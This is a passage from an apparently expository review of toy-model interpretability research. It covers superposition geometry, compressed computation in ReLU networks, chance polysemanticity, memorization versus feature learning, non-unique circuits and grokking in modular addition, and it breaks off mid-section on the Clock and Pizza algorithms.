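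Some combinations of features can't be recovered with any bias. If three features sit 120 degrees apart in a plane and all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, the same as for an input with no active features. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. The network can still learn this arrangement because, when features are rare, such inputs hardly ever occur in training.

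### Why the change is abrupt

Unequal importance changes the calculation. If the second feature has importance I, between 0 and 1, and the first has importance 1, dropping the second costs I(p/3 − p²/4) and sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The threshold is 0.57 for equally important features, 0.44 when the second is half as important as the first, and 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. A less important feature has to be rarer for the network to store it, because storing it also causes errors on the more important one.

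Elhage and colleagues calculated the theoretical losses of three arrangements: storing only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. They then trained networks over a grid of settings, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. Both the theoretical and the trained results divided into regions, each corresponding to one of the three arrangements. Physicists use the same kind of map, called a phase diagram, to show the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

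The boundaries are sharp because each arrangement has its own smooth curve of loss against p, and the best arrangement is the one with the lowest curve. For equal features, the curves cross at p = 4/7. As p rises gradually past this value, the best weights jump from [1, −1] to [1, 0], and the slope of the lowest attainable loss drops from 0.38 to 0.05.

That argument compares only three fixed arrangements, so it could exaggerate how sharp the transitions are. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every pair of weights, leaving out the biases. He found that some transitions were abrupt, but in others the best weights changed gradually from one arrangement towards another, which explains a blurred area in the trained diagram. He also found a fourth arrangement, for important features that are often active, in which both weights are about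 0.71 and each output is the average of the two features. Part of its advantage comes from leaving out the biases. Without a bias, the loss is p/3 for dropping a feature and p/3 − p²/4 for averaging, but adding a bias that outputs the dropped feature's mean makes the two losses equal.

### Fractions of a dimension

To describe larger networks, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

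Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The sum in the denominator of Dᵢ includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. When two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, each contributes 1 to the sum, so Dᵢ = 1/2. In a regular pentagon of features of length 1, feature i contributes 1, its two neighbours contribute 0.31² ≈ 0.095 each, and the other two contribute 0.81² ≈ 0.655 each. The sum is 2.5, so Dᵢ = 2/5.

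The researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. As the features became rarer, the average share of a dimension per feature stayed close to 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, close to 1/2, rather than falling steadily as one might expect. In the range near 1/2, the network had arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The shares for individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a particular geometric arrangement of features.

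| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like solid with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Thirty dimensions have room for many such groups, and the groups lie at right angles to one another, so features in different groups don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid (two pyramids joined at the base), which consists of a triangle and an opposite pair on a separate axis. The three features in the triangle each have a value of 2/3 and the two in the pair each have 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. The total is still 3.

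The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. They do so because, when all stored features have length 1 and equal importance and the biases are zero, the first term of L₁ is constant and training only has to spread the directions so that the positive overlaps are small. This repulsion follows a different rule from the electrical one, but eight charges on a sphere also form a square antiprism rather than a cube.

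### Unequal and related features

Features in natural data differ in frequency, so Elhage and colleagues took the pentagon, with every feature active in 5% of samples, and changed the frequency of one feature. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. These shifts were gradual until the feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others. At that point the pentagon abruptly gave way to two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

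Which features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Features that are never active together tend to end up opposite each other, where they would interfere most if they ever coincided. Features that always occur together end up side by side if there is no room to place them at right angles. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, each set active as a block, the ten directions within each set were almost perpendicular. The network as a whole was in superposition, but a researcher who looked only at inputs from one set would have seen hardly any.

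The arrangements also form in steps. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionalities of individual features jumped between values during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. McGrath's exact calculation offers a possible explanation. Some settings have two separate minima, and a feature may jump from one to the other.

### Which runs the figures show

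Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point in the phase diagrams, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the distorted pentagons, they fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss, because training in two dimensions often got stuck in the wrong shape. The phase diagrams therefore show typical behaviour with the worst run in ten removed, whereas the pentagons show only the best arrangement found.

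When plotted, the inferior runs fell on two curves, one for pentagons and one for pairs, that crossed where the best shape changed. This crossing is direct evidence for the explanation of the abrupt change, and keeping only the best runs would have hidden it.

The main results are unlikely to come from a coding mistake, because researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced many of them with their own programs, written from an early draft of the paper. Redwood's team also found that the phase diagram looked quite different when they replaced the ReLU with other activation functions. Two of the original authors later reported that the shapes are cleaner with more features and longer training. Superposition in this kind of network is therefore well established, but the details depend on the design.

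### Why the fractions are so regular

Inspired by these experiments, Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research studied a quantity they called "feature capacity". Shi and colleagues show that it is identical to dimensionality. They also show that the dimensionalities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions the features share.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, measured how much of the budget networks use. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features each, between 16 and 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity, and found that the total was close to m throughout. They then proved what must be true of a network that uses the budget completely. Their proof concerns the matrix F = WWᵀ, which adds up the contributions of all the features to the m-dimensional space. If the total is exactly m, then

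FWᵢ = λWᵢ

for every feature, which means that F stretches each feature's direction by some factor λ without turning it. Features with different values of λ must lie in perpendicular subspaces. Within each subspace the features form a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers all directions evenly.

The fractions follow because k features of length 1 that cover d dimensions evenly have λ = k/d, so each has a dimensionality of 1/λ = d/k. This is 2/3 for a triangle, where λ = 3/2, and 2/5 for a pentagon, where λ = 5/2. The split of the bipyramid into a triangle and a pair also follows, because the two have different values of λ.

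Even coverage doesn't determine the shape, however. Four directions in a plane at 0, 30, 90 and 120 degrees cover it evenly and have a dimensionality of 1/2 each, just like two opposite pairs. But the directions at 0 and 30 degrees have an overlap of +0.87, which would cause large errors, while the opposite pairs have no positive overlaps. Even coverage explains the fractions, but the network learns these particular shapes because the ReLU zeroes the negative outputs that negative overlaps produce. A researcher who measures a value of 1/2 therefore still has to check the directions before reporting an opposite pair.

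The proof assumes full use of the budget and doesn't show why training leads there. At high sparsity the total falls slightly short of m and some features spread over several subspaces, so the theorem holds only approximately. Ivanov and colleagues checked the condition only in toy models.

### Ten thousand features

The shapes describe groups of a few features. *Emergent phases of superposition* studies the same network with 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. All the features have the same importance and frequency, yet narrow networks give some of them directions of substantial length and the rest directions of almost zero length. As the width m grows, more features get directions of substantial length, until the network represents all of them with nearly equal lengths. At every width, the network represents more than m features.

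The width at which the last features get a place grows in proportion to

E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 this expression is about 265, which has to be multiplied by a constant that depends on how feature strengths vary. The explanation repeats the two-feature calculation on a larger scale. With thousands of overlapping directions, the interference on any one feature behaves like random noise, and its variance shrinks as m grows. A dropped feature costs an amount proportional to p, whatever the width. A stored feature costs an amount proportional to p²(n/m)log(1/p). In a narrow network the second amount is larger, so the network leaves some features out, which also reduces the noise for those it keeps. The critical width is where the two costs become comparable.

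This predicts how the loss depends on the network's size, and the trained networks match the prediction. Below the critical width, adding dimensions reduces the loss only slightly, and the loss is proportional to the number of active features. Well above it, doubling the width halves the loss, which grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. If some features are more common than others, the network represents the common ones first, the critical width increases, and the loss falls.

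The fraction of represented features rises continuously to 1 here, in contrast to the jump in the two-feature case. Both results can be true because a single feature may switch abruptly while the total over thousands of features changes smoothly.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many features can be active at once before the readout fails. It treats features as on or off and requires the network to identify exactly which ones are on, a goal that is easier to prove things about than a small squared error. If the directions cover the space almost evenly, have small overlaps and come with a suitable negative bias, the readout is right with high probability for random sets of up to about m/log n active features. A guarantee for every possible set is much weaker, covering only about √m active features for the most evenly spaced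 directions. The overlaps between such directions are around 1/√m in size. In a random set, the positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, but one could deliberately choose √m features whose overlaps with an inactive feature all have the same sign, which would produce a false reading as large as a true one.

Elhage and colleagues had observed a similar weakness in their trained networks. They changed inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length, in the direction calculated to increase the error most. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training targets the average error, not the worst-case error.

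### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, and "perhaps" also the link with vulnerability to small, hostile changes in the input. They expected this because the toy models fitted what researchers had already seen. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have a larger proportion of polysemantic neurons. Later layers also detect more specific features, such as floppy ears instead of edges. Specific features are rarer in images, and the toy models produce more superposition when features are rarer. But they knew these facts when they built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

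The expectation about neurons rests on a variant of the network. In the basic version, the m stored numbers don't behave like neurons, because rotating all the directions together leaves the output unchanged. The variant applies a ReLU to the stored numbers as well, which makes each of them a distinct unit. When features were common, each had its own neuron, and as they became rarer, several shared one. At intermediate sparsity, a single network had both kinds of neuron. "Toy Models of Superposition" notes a weakness in this design, which is that the extra ReLU does nothing useful for the task and training bypasses it where possible. If the hidden layer has a bias, for example, training shifts every neuron into the range where the ReLU has no effect. A further variant, which has to compute with its features and needs the ReLU to do it, produced a similar mixture.

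They were less sure of the jumps during training and of the geometry. They thought there was a good chance that the shapes, which seemed "too elegant to be true", were at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Results from related models support that doubt. Shi and colleagues report that a version with a quadratic objective tends to put its features into one large shared block, whereas the ReLU network forms many small polygons and polyhedra. They also report that correlated data can produce clusters and rings.

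## Checking that the network solved the intended problem

The superposition experiment had a good control, a linear network that lacked only the ReLU. Many toy experiments have more parts, and a part the researcher added for another purpose can produce the result by itself. In the best-documented case, one paper reported an effect, a second found that such a part could produce it, and a third changed the experiment to get the original effect.

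### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built what looked like a small example. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and received 100 sparse features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. For every feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection, which adds the input to the neurons' output, could supply the x, leaving the 50 neurons to supply 100 ReLUs.

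The obvious solution is to give 50 of the features a neuron each and ignore the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and its square then averages 1/3, so ignoring it adds an average of 1/6 to the loss. Averaged over all the features, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, and its weights didn't favour any particular half of the features. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" and warned that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

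### A hidden term in the target

In a realistic network, features don't line up with single dimensions. To imitate this, Braun and colleagues gave each feature a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions and read the outputs along the same directions. Such directions are almost perpendicular, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. Suppose two features overlap by this much and only the first is active, with strength 1. The residual connection gives 1 for the first feature and 0.03 for the second. The correct outputs are 2 and 0, so the neurons have to add 1 and −0.03.

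Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, worked this out for all the features together. What the neurons really had to fit was

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a 100-by-100 matrix of the overlaps with their signs reversed. Each entry of M is small, but every feature has 99 of them. Their squares add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for the feature's own ReLU at full strength.

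The formula proves that the target has an extra term, but not that the term matters. Braun and colleagues had considered the residual connection and suspected that it only helped training. Bhagat and colleagues therefore trained a plain one-layer network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, so that they could vary M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the obvious solution. As they increased the size of M's entries from zero, the loss at first fell almost linearly. It was lowest when the entries were near 0.03, about the size of the overlaps in the original experiment, and then rose again.

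Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether the mixing only helped the network find a good solution during training. If so, a network that had already found that solution should keep its advantage without the mixing. But when they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training it on the clean target, its loss immediately jumped to the level of the obvious solution or higher.

A case with two features suggests why the extra term in the target makes the task easier. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the clean target is half of each input. If M adds 0.3 of each feature to the other's output, the linear part of each output is 0.8 times the input when the two inputs are equal, but only 0.2 times the input when they are opposite. A network with too few neurons can fit the large part and lose little accuracy by neglecting the small one. Without mixing, both factors are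 0.5, so favoring one gains nothing. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace that M amplifies.

That is only a partial explanation. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from M alone. This network beat the obvious solution over a range of mixing strengths but didn't match the trained network, and they said they hadn't fully worked out the mechanism. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

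Braun and colleagues had also tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which made it look as if the networks had all learned one solution that hardly depended on sparsity. Bhagat and colleagues tested each of theirs at many levels of sparsity and found two kinds of solution. Networks trained on sparse data spread their weights over all the features, while those trained on dense data gave half the features a neuron each and output a constant for the others.

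### Changing the loss

The negative result left open whether the same 50 neurons could learn to share the computation under other conditions. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the loss and removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x). Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely researchers correcting their own work.

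The usual loss adds up the squares of the errors, while the new one adds up their fourth powers. With one feature active at strength 1, a network that handles half of the features makes an error of either 0 or 1, depending on whether it handles the active one. Suppose a network that shares its neurons among features outputs 0.8 instead of 1 for the active feature and 0.1 instead of 0 for each of 50 inactive features.

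| | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Serving half of the features (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sharing: active feature | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Sharing: 50 false readings | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| Sharing: total | 0.54 | 0.0066 |

Sharing is slightly worse under squared error but about 75 times better under the fourth power, because an error of 1 still adds 1 to the loss while an error of 0.1 adds a hundredth of what it did before. The numbers in the table are invented, but the trained network does reduce its outputs to about 0.81 of the correct value, which also reduces the false readings.

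Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the error was spread across features by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the others all have the same error. Under squared error it was 0.999. For the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts. This answers the complaint about single runs, at least for the main point that, without the mixing, squared error reliably produces the obvious solution.

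The storage networks in the previous section learned to share dimensions when trained with squared error. One difference is that they had a ReLU after the readout, which removed negative false readings. The compressed-computation network has no ReLU there, so every false reading stays in its output.

### What the shared solution looks like

An even spread of errors suggests that features share neurons but doesn't explain how. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a code in the weights, in which each feature strongly activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, with weights of about 0.34, and has slightly negative weights to the others. Each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The readout is close to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. A feature's output is therefore high when its whole set is active, and another feature that shares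 one or two of those neurons causes only a small false reading.

They tested this account by intervening on the network. If each feature is identified by the set of neurons it activates, moving feature A's activity onto feature B's neurons should make the network output B. This happened for every pair of features whose sets were the same size. They also replaced the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse, which raised the loss by only 15%.

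Finally, they rebuilt the network from its code and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas serving only half of the features gave 28 times the trained loss. The reconstruction is much stronger evidence than the original comparison with the obvious solution, because if the trained network had exploited some unnoticed quirk, a network rebuilt from three numbers probably wouldn't have come so close to its loss.

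They also put the random directions back without the residual connection and got the same solution. The random directions had therefore produced the mixing only in combination with the residual connection.

Some of the mechanism remains unexplained. The weights within a feature's set vary, and making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But the weights vary about as much in a designed code where every neuron serves the same number of features. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used the code.

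The result is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. It doesn't show how common this is elsewhere, since raising the exponent in the loss from 2 (squared error) to 2.5 was enough to replace one solution with another. Language models train on yet another loss, based on the probability they assign to the correct next word.

### Polysemantic neurons with neurons to spare

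Researchers often attribute polysemantic neurons to a shortage of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance, even when neurons are plentiful. Their network resembles the one that Elhage and colleagues used but has at least as many hidden neurons as features. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start, so two features can end up on the same neuron by chance.

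Sometimes the same neuron has the largest starting weight for two features. If the two weights have opposite signs, both features can stay on that neuron. The final ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active, as it does for any opposite pair, so training does not push them onto separate neurons.

The expected number of such neurons can be calculated from the number of features, n, and the number of neurons, m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features. The two features in a pair start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still 4 in a network with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the counts followed the formula.

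Varying the width in this way also distinguishes the two explanations. If a shortage of neurons were the cause, polysemantic neurons would disappear once every feature could have its own neuron. Here it takes more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons below one. The result depends on the data, in which only one feature was active at a time. If two features on the same neuron were sometimes active together, they would partly cancel, and moving one of them to another neuron would reduce the loss.

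The starting weights and biases matter in other toy models too. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting the biases at negative values got neurons to respond to one feature each about as well as the best penalty on activations did, and the loss was no worse. The task and the number of neurons were the same, so they don't determine on their own how many neurons become polysemantic.

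Networks may also share neurons because sharing works well. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to output, for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 inputs, whether both inputs were active. Earlier theoretical work had proposed solutions in which each neuron responds to only a few inputs, but in the trained networks every neuron contributed to every output. This happened even in networks with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own.

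In the solution that Newgas found, each neuron gives every input one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: both weights positive, both negative, or one of each in either order. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, the groups respond like this:

| Active inputs | Both positive | First positive | Second positive | Both negative |
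|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives the right answers: 0, 0, 0 and 1. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout averages over many neurons in each group, so more neurons mean smaller errors. Even a network with spare neurons therefore reduces its error by using all of them for every pair.

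When 10 or more inputs were active at once, some of the networks stopped solving the intended problem. They output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs in a pair, giving 0.8 when both were active and 0.4 when only one was. This reduces the loss without detecting pairs. Others left the first layer close to its random starting weights and relied entirely on the readout.

### Too few training examples

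Elhage and colleagues trained on an effectively unlimited supply of new samples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of examples. They used 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and only two hidden dimensions, so that they could plot everything.

When Henighan and colleagues plotted the feature directions of a network trained on a small training set, they got a messy scatter. But when they plotted the hidden vector of each training example, the points formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, because the network had stored the examples. With a large training set, the network represented five features as directions forming a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes neither plot was tidy, and the error on new inputs rose and then fell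 as the training set grew.

A researcher who used a small training set and plotted only the features might have concluded that superposition has no orderly geometry. Henighan and colleagues chose their settings to make the effect as clear as possible. For example, they scaled all inputs to the same length, which makes examples easier to store.

The network might switch from storing examples to storing features because the training penalty on large weights limits how many examples it can store. Alternatively, it might be unable to tell the features apart until each has appeared several times, in different combinations. Adam Jermyn tested both explanations in a comment published with the paper. The timing of the switch depended on how often the features occurred, not on the size of the penalty. At each frequency he tested, the network switched when every feature had appeared about ten times.

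To an order of magnitude, a training set needs at least 10/p examples, which is 10,000 when p = 0.001. When Jermyn repeated the main experiment, the network began to learn features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the reason. The pattern was also less clean with more hidden dimensions.

A large training set can still contain duplicates. In one of Jermyn's networks, trained on 30,000 examples, an example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features.

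### The best run and the usual run

Elhage and colleagues plotted the networks with the lowest loss when they showed their pentagons. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, but they also counted how often the geometry they described occurred.

One toy-model experiment used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a small internal state. The task was to repeat each input after a delay of k steps. The state has to represent an input due now differently from one due in two steps, so the two act like different features. With a delay of five steps, the network has to keep six such features apart in a state of only two numbers.

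A ReLU on the output again makes this possible by removing negative readings. In the best arrangement, only the input that is due has a positive reading, and the waiting inputs have negative ones. The networks with the lowest loss came close to this arrangement. For each of 12 combinations of delay and sparsity, Sharma and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks of each type and counted those that met simple criteria for the expected geometry.

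| Type of network | Share with the expected geometry |
|---|---|
| No ReLU | 11–31% |
| ReLU on the output only | 21–54% |
| ReLU on the state and the output | 8–31% |

These shares don't refute the account of the best solution, because training can fail to reach a better solution. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this in larger networks with a state of 100 numbers. Some of these networks gave the due input a negative reading, where a ReLU passes no training signal back. When the researchers replaced the ReLU with a version that lets a little of each negative value through, none of the networks failed in this way by their measure.

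Design choices made to produce clearer figures can also affect the results. In their main figures, Sharma and colleagues show networks in which the same weights determine how the state stores a feature and how the output reads it, as in the original superposition network. They chose this design partly because it makes the plots clearer. When they gave the readout its own weights, five features no longer formed a regular pentagon, and they report that the same is true of the original superposition results. The pentagon therefore depends on a constraint that the researchers imposed, which supports Elhage and colleagues' doubts about how far the exact shapes would carry over.

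### Several circuits for one behaviour

A researcher can choose the wrong explanation of a network even with a well-defined task, enough data and many runs, because several explanations can fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and looked for circuits, the parts of a network that account for some behaviour. They listed every candidate circuit, which is only possible for networks this small. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

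A network with four neurons shows how this can happen. Its task is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1. The network computes

½[ReLU(x + y) − 2ReLU(x + y − 1)] + ½[ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)]

and answers "true" if the result is above 0.25. The first bracket adds the inputs and corrects for the case where both are 1. The second measures the difference between them. Each bracket equals 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

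If a researcher deletes the second pair of neurons, the result is 0 or 0.5, and all four answers are still right. The same happens if they delete the first pair instead. A search for the smallest part that gives the right answers would therefore find two circuits with different algorithms, although the network uses both.

Stricter measurements show that neither circuit accounts for the whole network, because the output halves in size when either pair acts alone. The unusual input (2, 0) also separates the two circuits, since the first pair alone gives 0 and the second pair alone gives 1. Researchers have found different algorithms in networks trained on modular addition, so the problem isn't limited to tiny examples.

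How much this matters depends on the claim. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained network's code with codes they designed, which assigned features to different sets of neurons. With the same three-number recipe, the best of these codes gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss, and the trained code gave 1.13 times. The assignment of neurons to features is therefore largely arbitrary, but the claim that the network uses a sparse code with small overlaps doesn't depend on that assignment.

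### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no training and leave the most demanding for last.

1. Write out the effective target. Combine every fixed part of the network, such as an embedding or a residual connection, with the intended target, and work out what is left for the trainable weights to fit. If a term appears that nobody intended, estimate its total size over all outputs, since many small entries can add up.

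2. Compare the network with naive solutions, such as serving as many features as there are neurons and outputting the best constant for the rest. An untrained first layer with a fitted readout is another useful comparison. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random layers already allow a linear readout to detect every pair of active inputs, so a successful readout doesn't show that training created anything.

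3. Remove the suspected cause and change nothing else. Then vary its strength, because a result that grows with it is harder to blame on chance. If the suspected cause might only have helped training, remove it from a network that has finished training too.

4. Vary the loss, the random start, the width and the number of training examples. Test each network on new data and at levels of sparsity other than the one used in training. Report the share of runs that show the result next to the best run, and fix the criteria for counting a run before looking at the plots.

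5. Predict the outcome of an intervention before carrying it out. The best intervention is one for which rival explanations predict different outcomes, such as moving activity from one feature's neurons to another's or using an input that never occurred in training. Rebuilding the network from the proposed explanation is stricter still, because the remaining difference in loss measures how much the explanation leaves out.

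## Toy tasks with exact rules: modular addition and in-context learning

In most of the experiments so far, the ground truth was a list of features. It can also be a rule, such as "add two numbers and wrap around to 0 at 113". The researcher then knows the correct output for every input but not how the network will compute it, because many algorithms can produce the same outputs. Two such tasks, modular addition and learning from examples in a prompt, resemble things language models do, so researchers can look for the toy network's algorithm in a language model.

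The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and keeps a vector for each one. Attention heads copy information between positions, and layers of neurons process each position separately. At the end, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit.

### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed generalization in 2022, called it grokking.

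Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, their networks memorized the training pairs and never generalized. With enough training data, the errors on training and test pairs fell together, with no delay between them.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle and combines the two numbers according to the identities

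cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Angles repeat after a full turn, just as sums modulo 113 return to 0 at 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. For each candidate answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2, is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

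cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22,

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97.

The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9 degrees, which is two steps from zero. The first row of the table shows the scores for the seven candidates, and the second row shows their scores with k = 2, which doubles every angle.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
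| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the rows increases the gap between the right answer and the next-highest answer from 0.38 to 1.60, because only the right answer scores high on both frequencies. Adding frequencies matters more with 113 numbers, where any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

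### Evidence from ablations

The first clue was that the weights turning numbers into vectors contained only six non-negligible frequencies, five of which were used by later parts of the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation.

A pattern in the weights could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured how the loss changed. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and the intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

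Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In a similar test one step earlier, on the neurons' output, keeping only the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Since removing what the explanation leaves out lowered the loss, those parts were slightly harmful, which is good evidence that the explanation isn't missing an important part of the network.

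Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to study the long delay. They saved copies of the network throughout training and tested each one with the five final frequencies removed, and again with only those frequencies kept. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized, and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric algorithm gradually took over on the training pairs, although test accuracy hardly changed. The sudden jump in test accuracy came only in the last stage, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the algorithm. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

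### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric identities require multiplication, which attention can do more easily than a layer of ReLU neurons. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that the attention only added the vectors for the two numbers. Both networks learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The paper uses the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and reports that the network with constant attention used a different one, the "Pizza".

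The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, equivalent to 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The numbers 6 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the same direction. But the midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, while that of 6 and 3 is only 0.22 away, so the signal for the second pair is much weaker. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so no later step could tell these pairs apart. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

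The two algorithms predict different logits:

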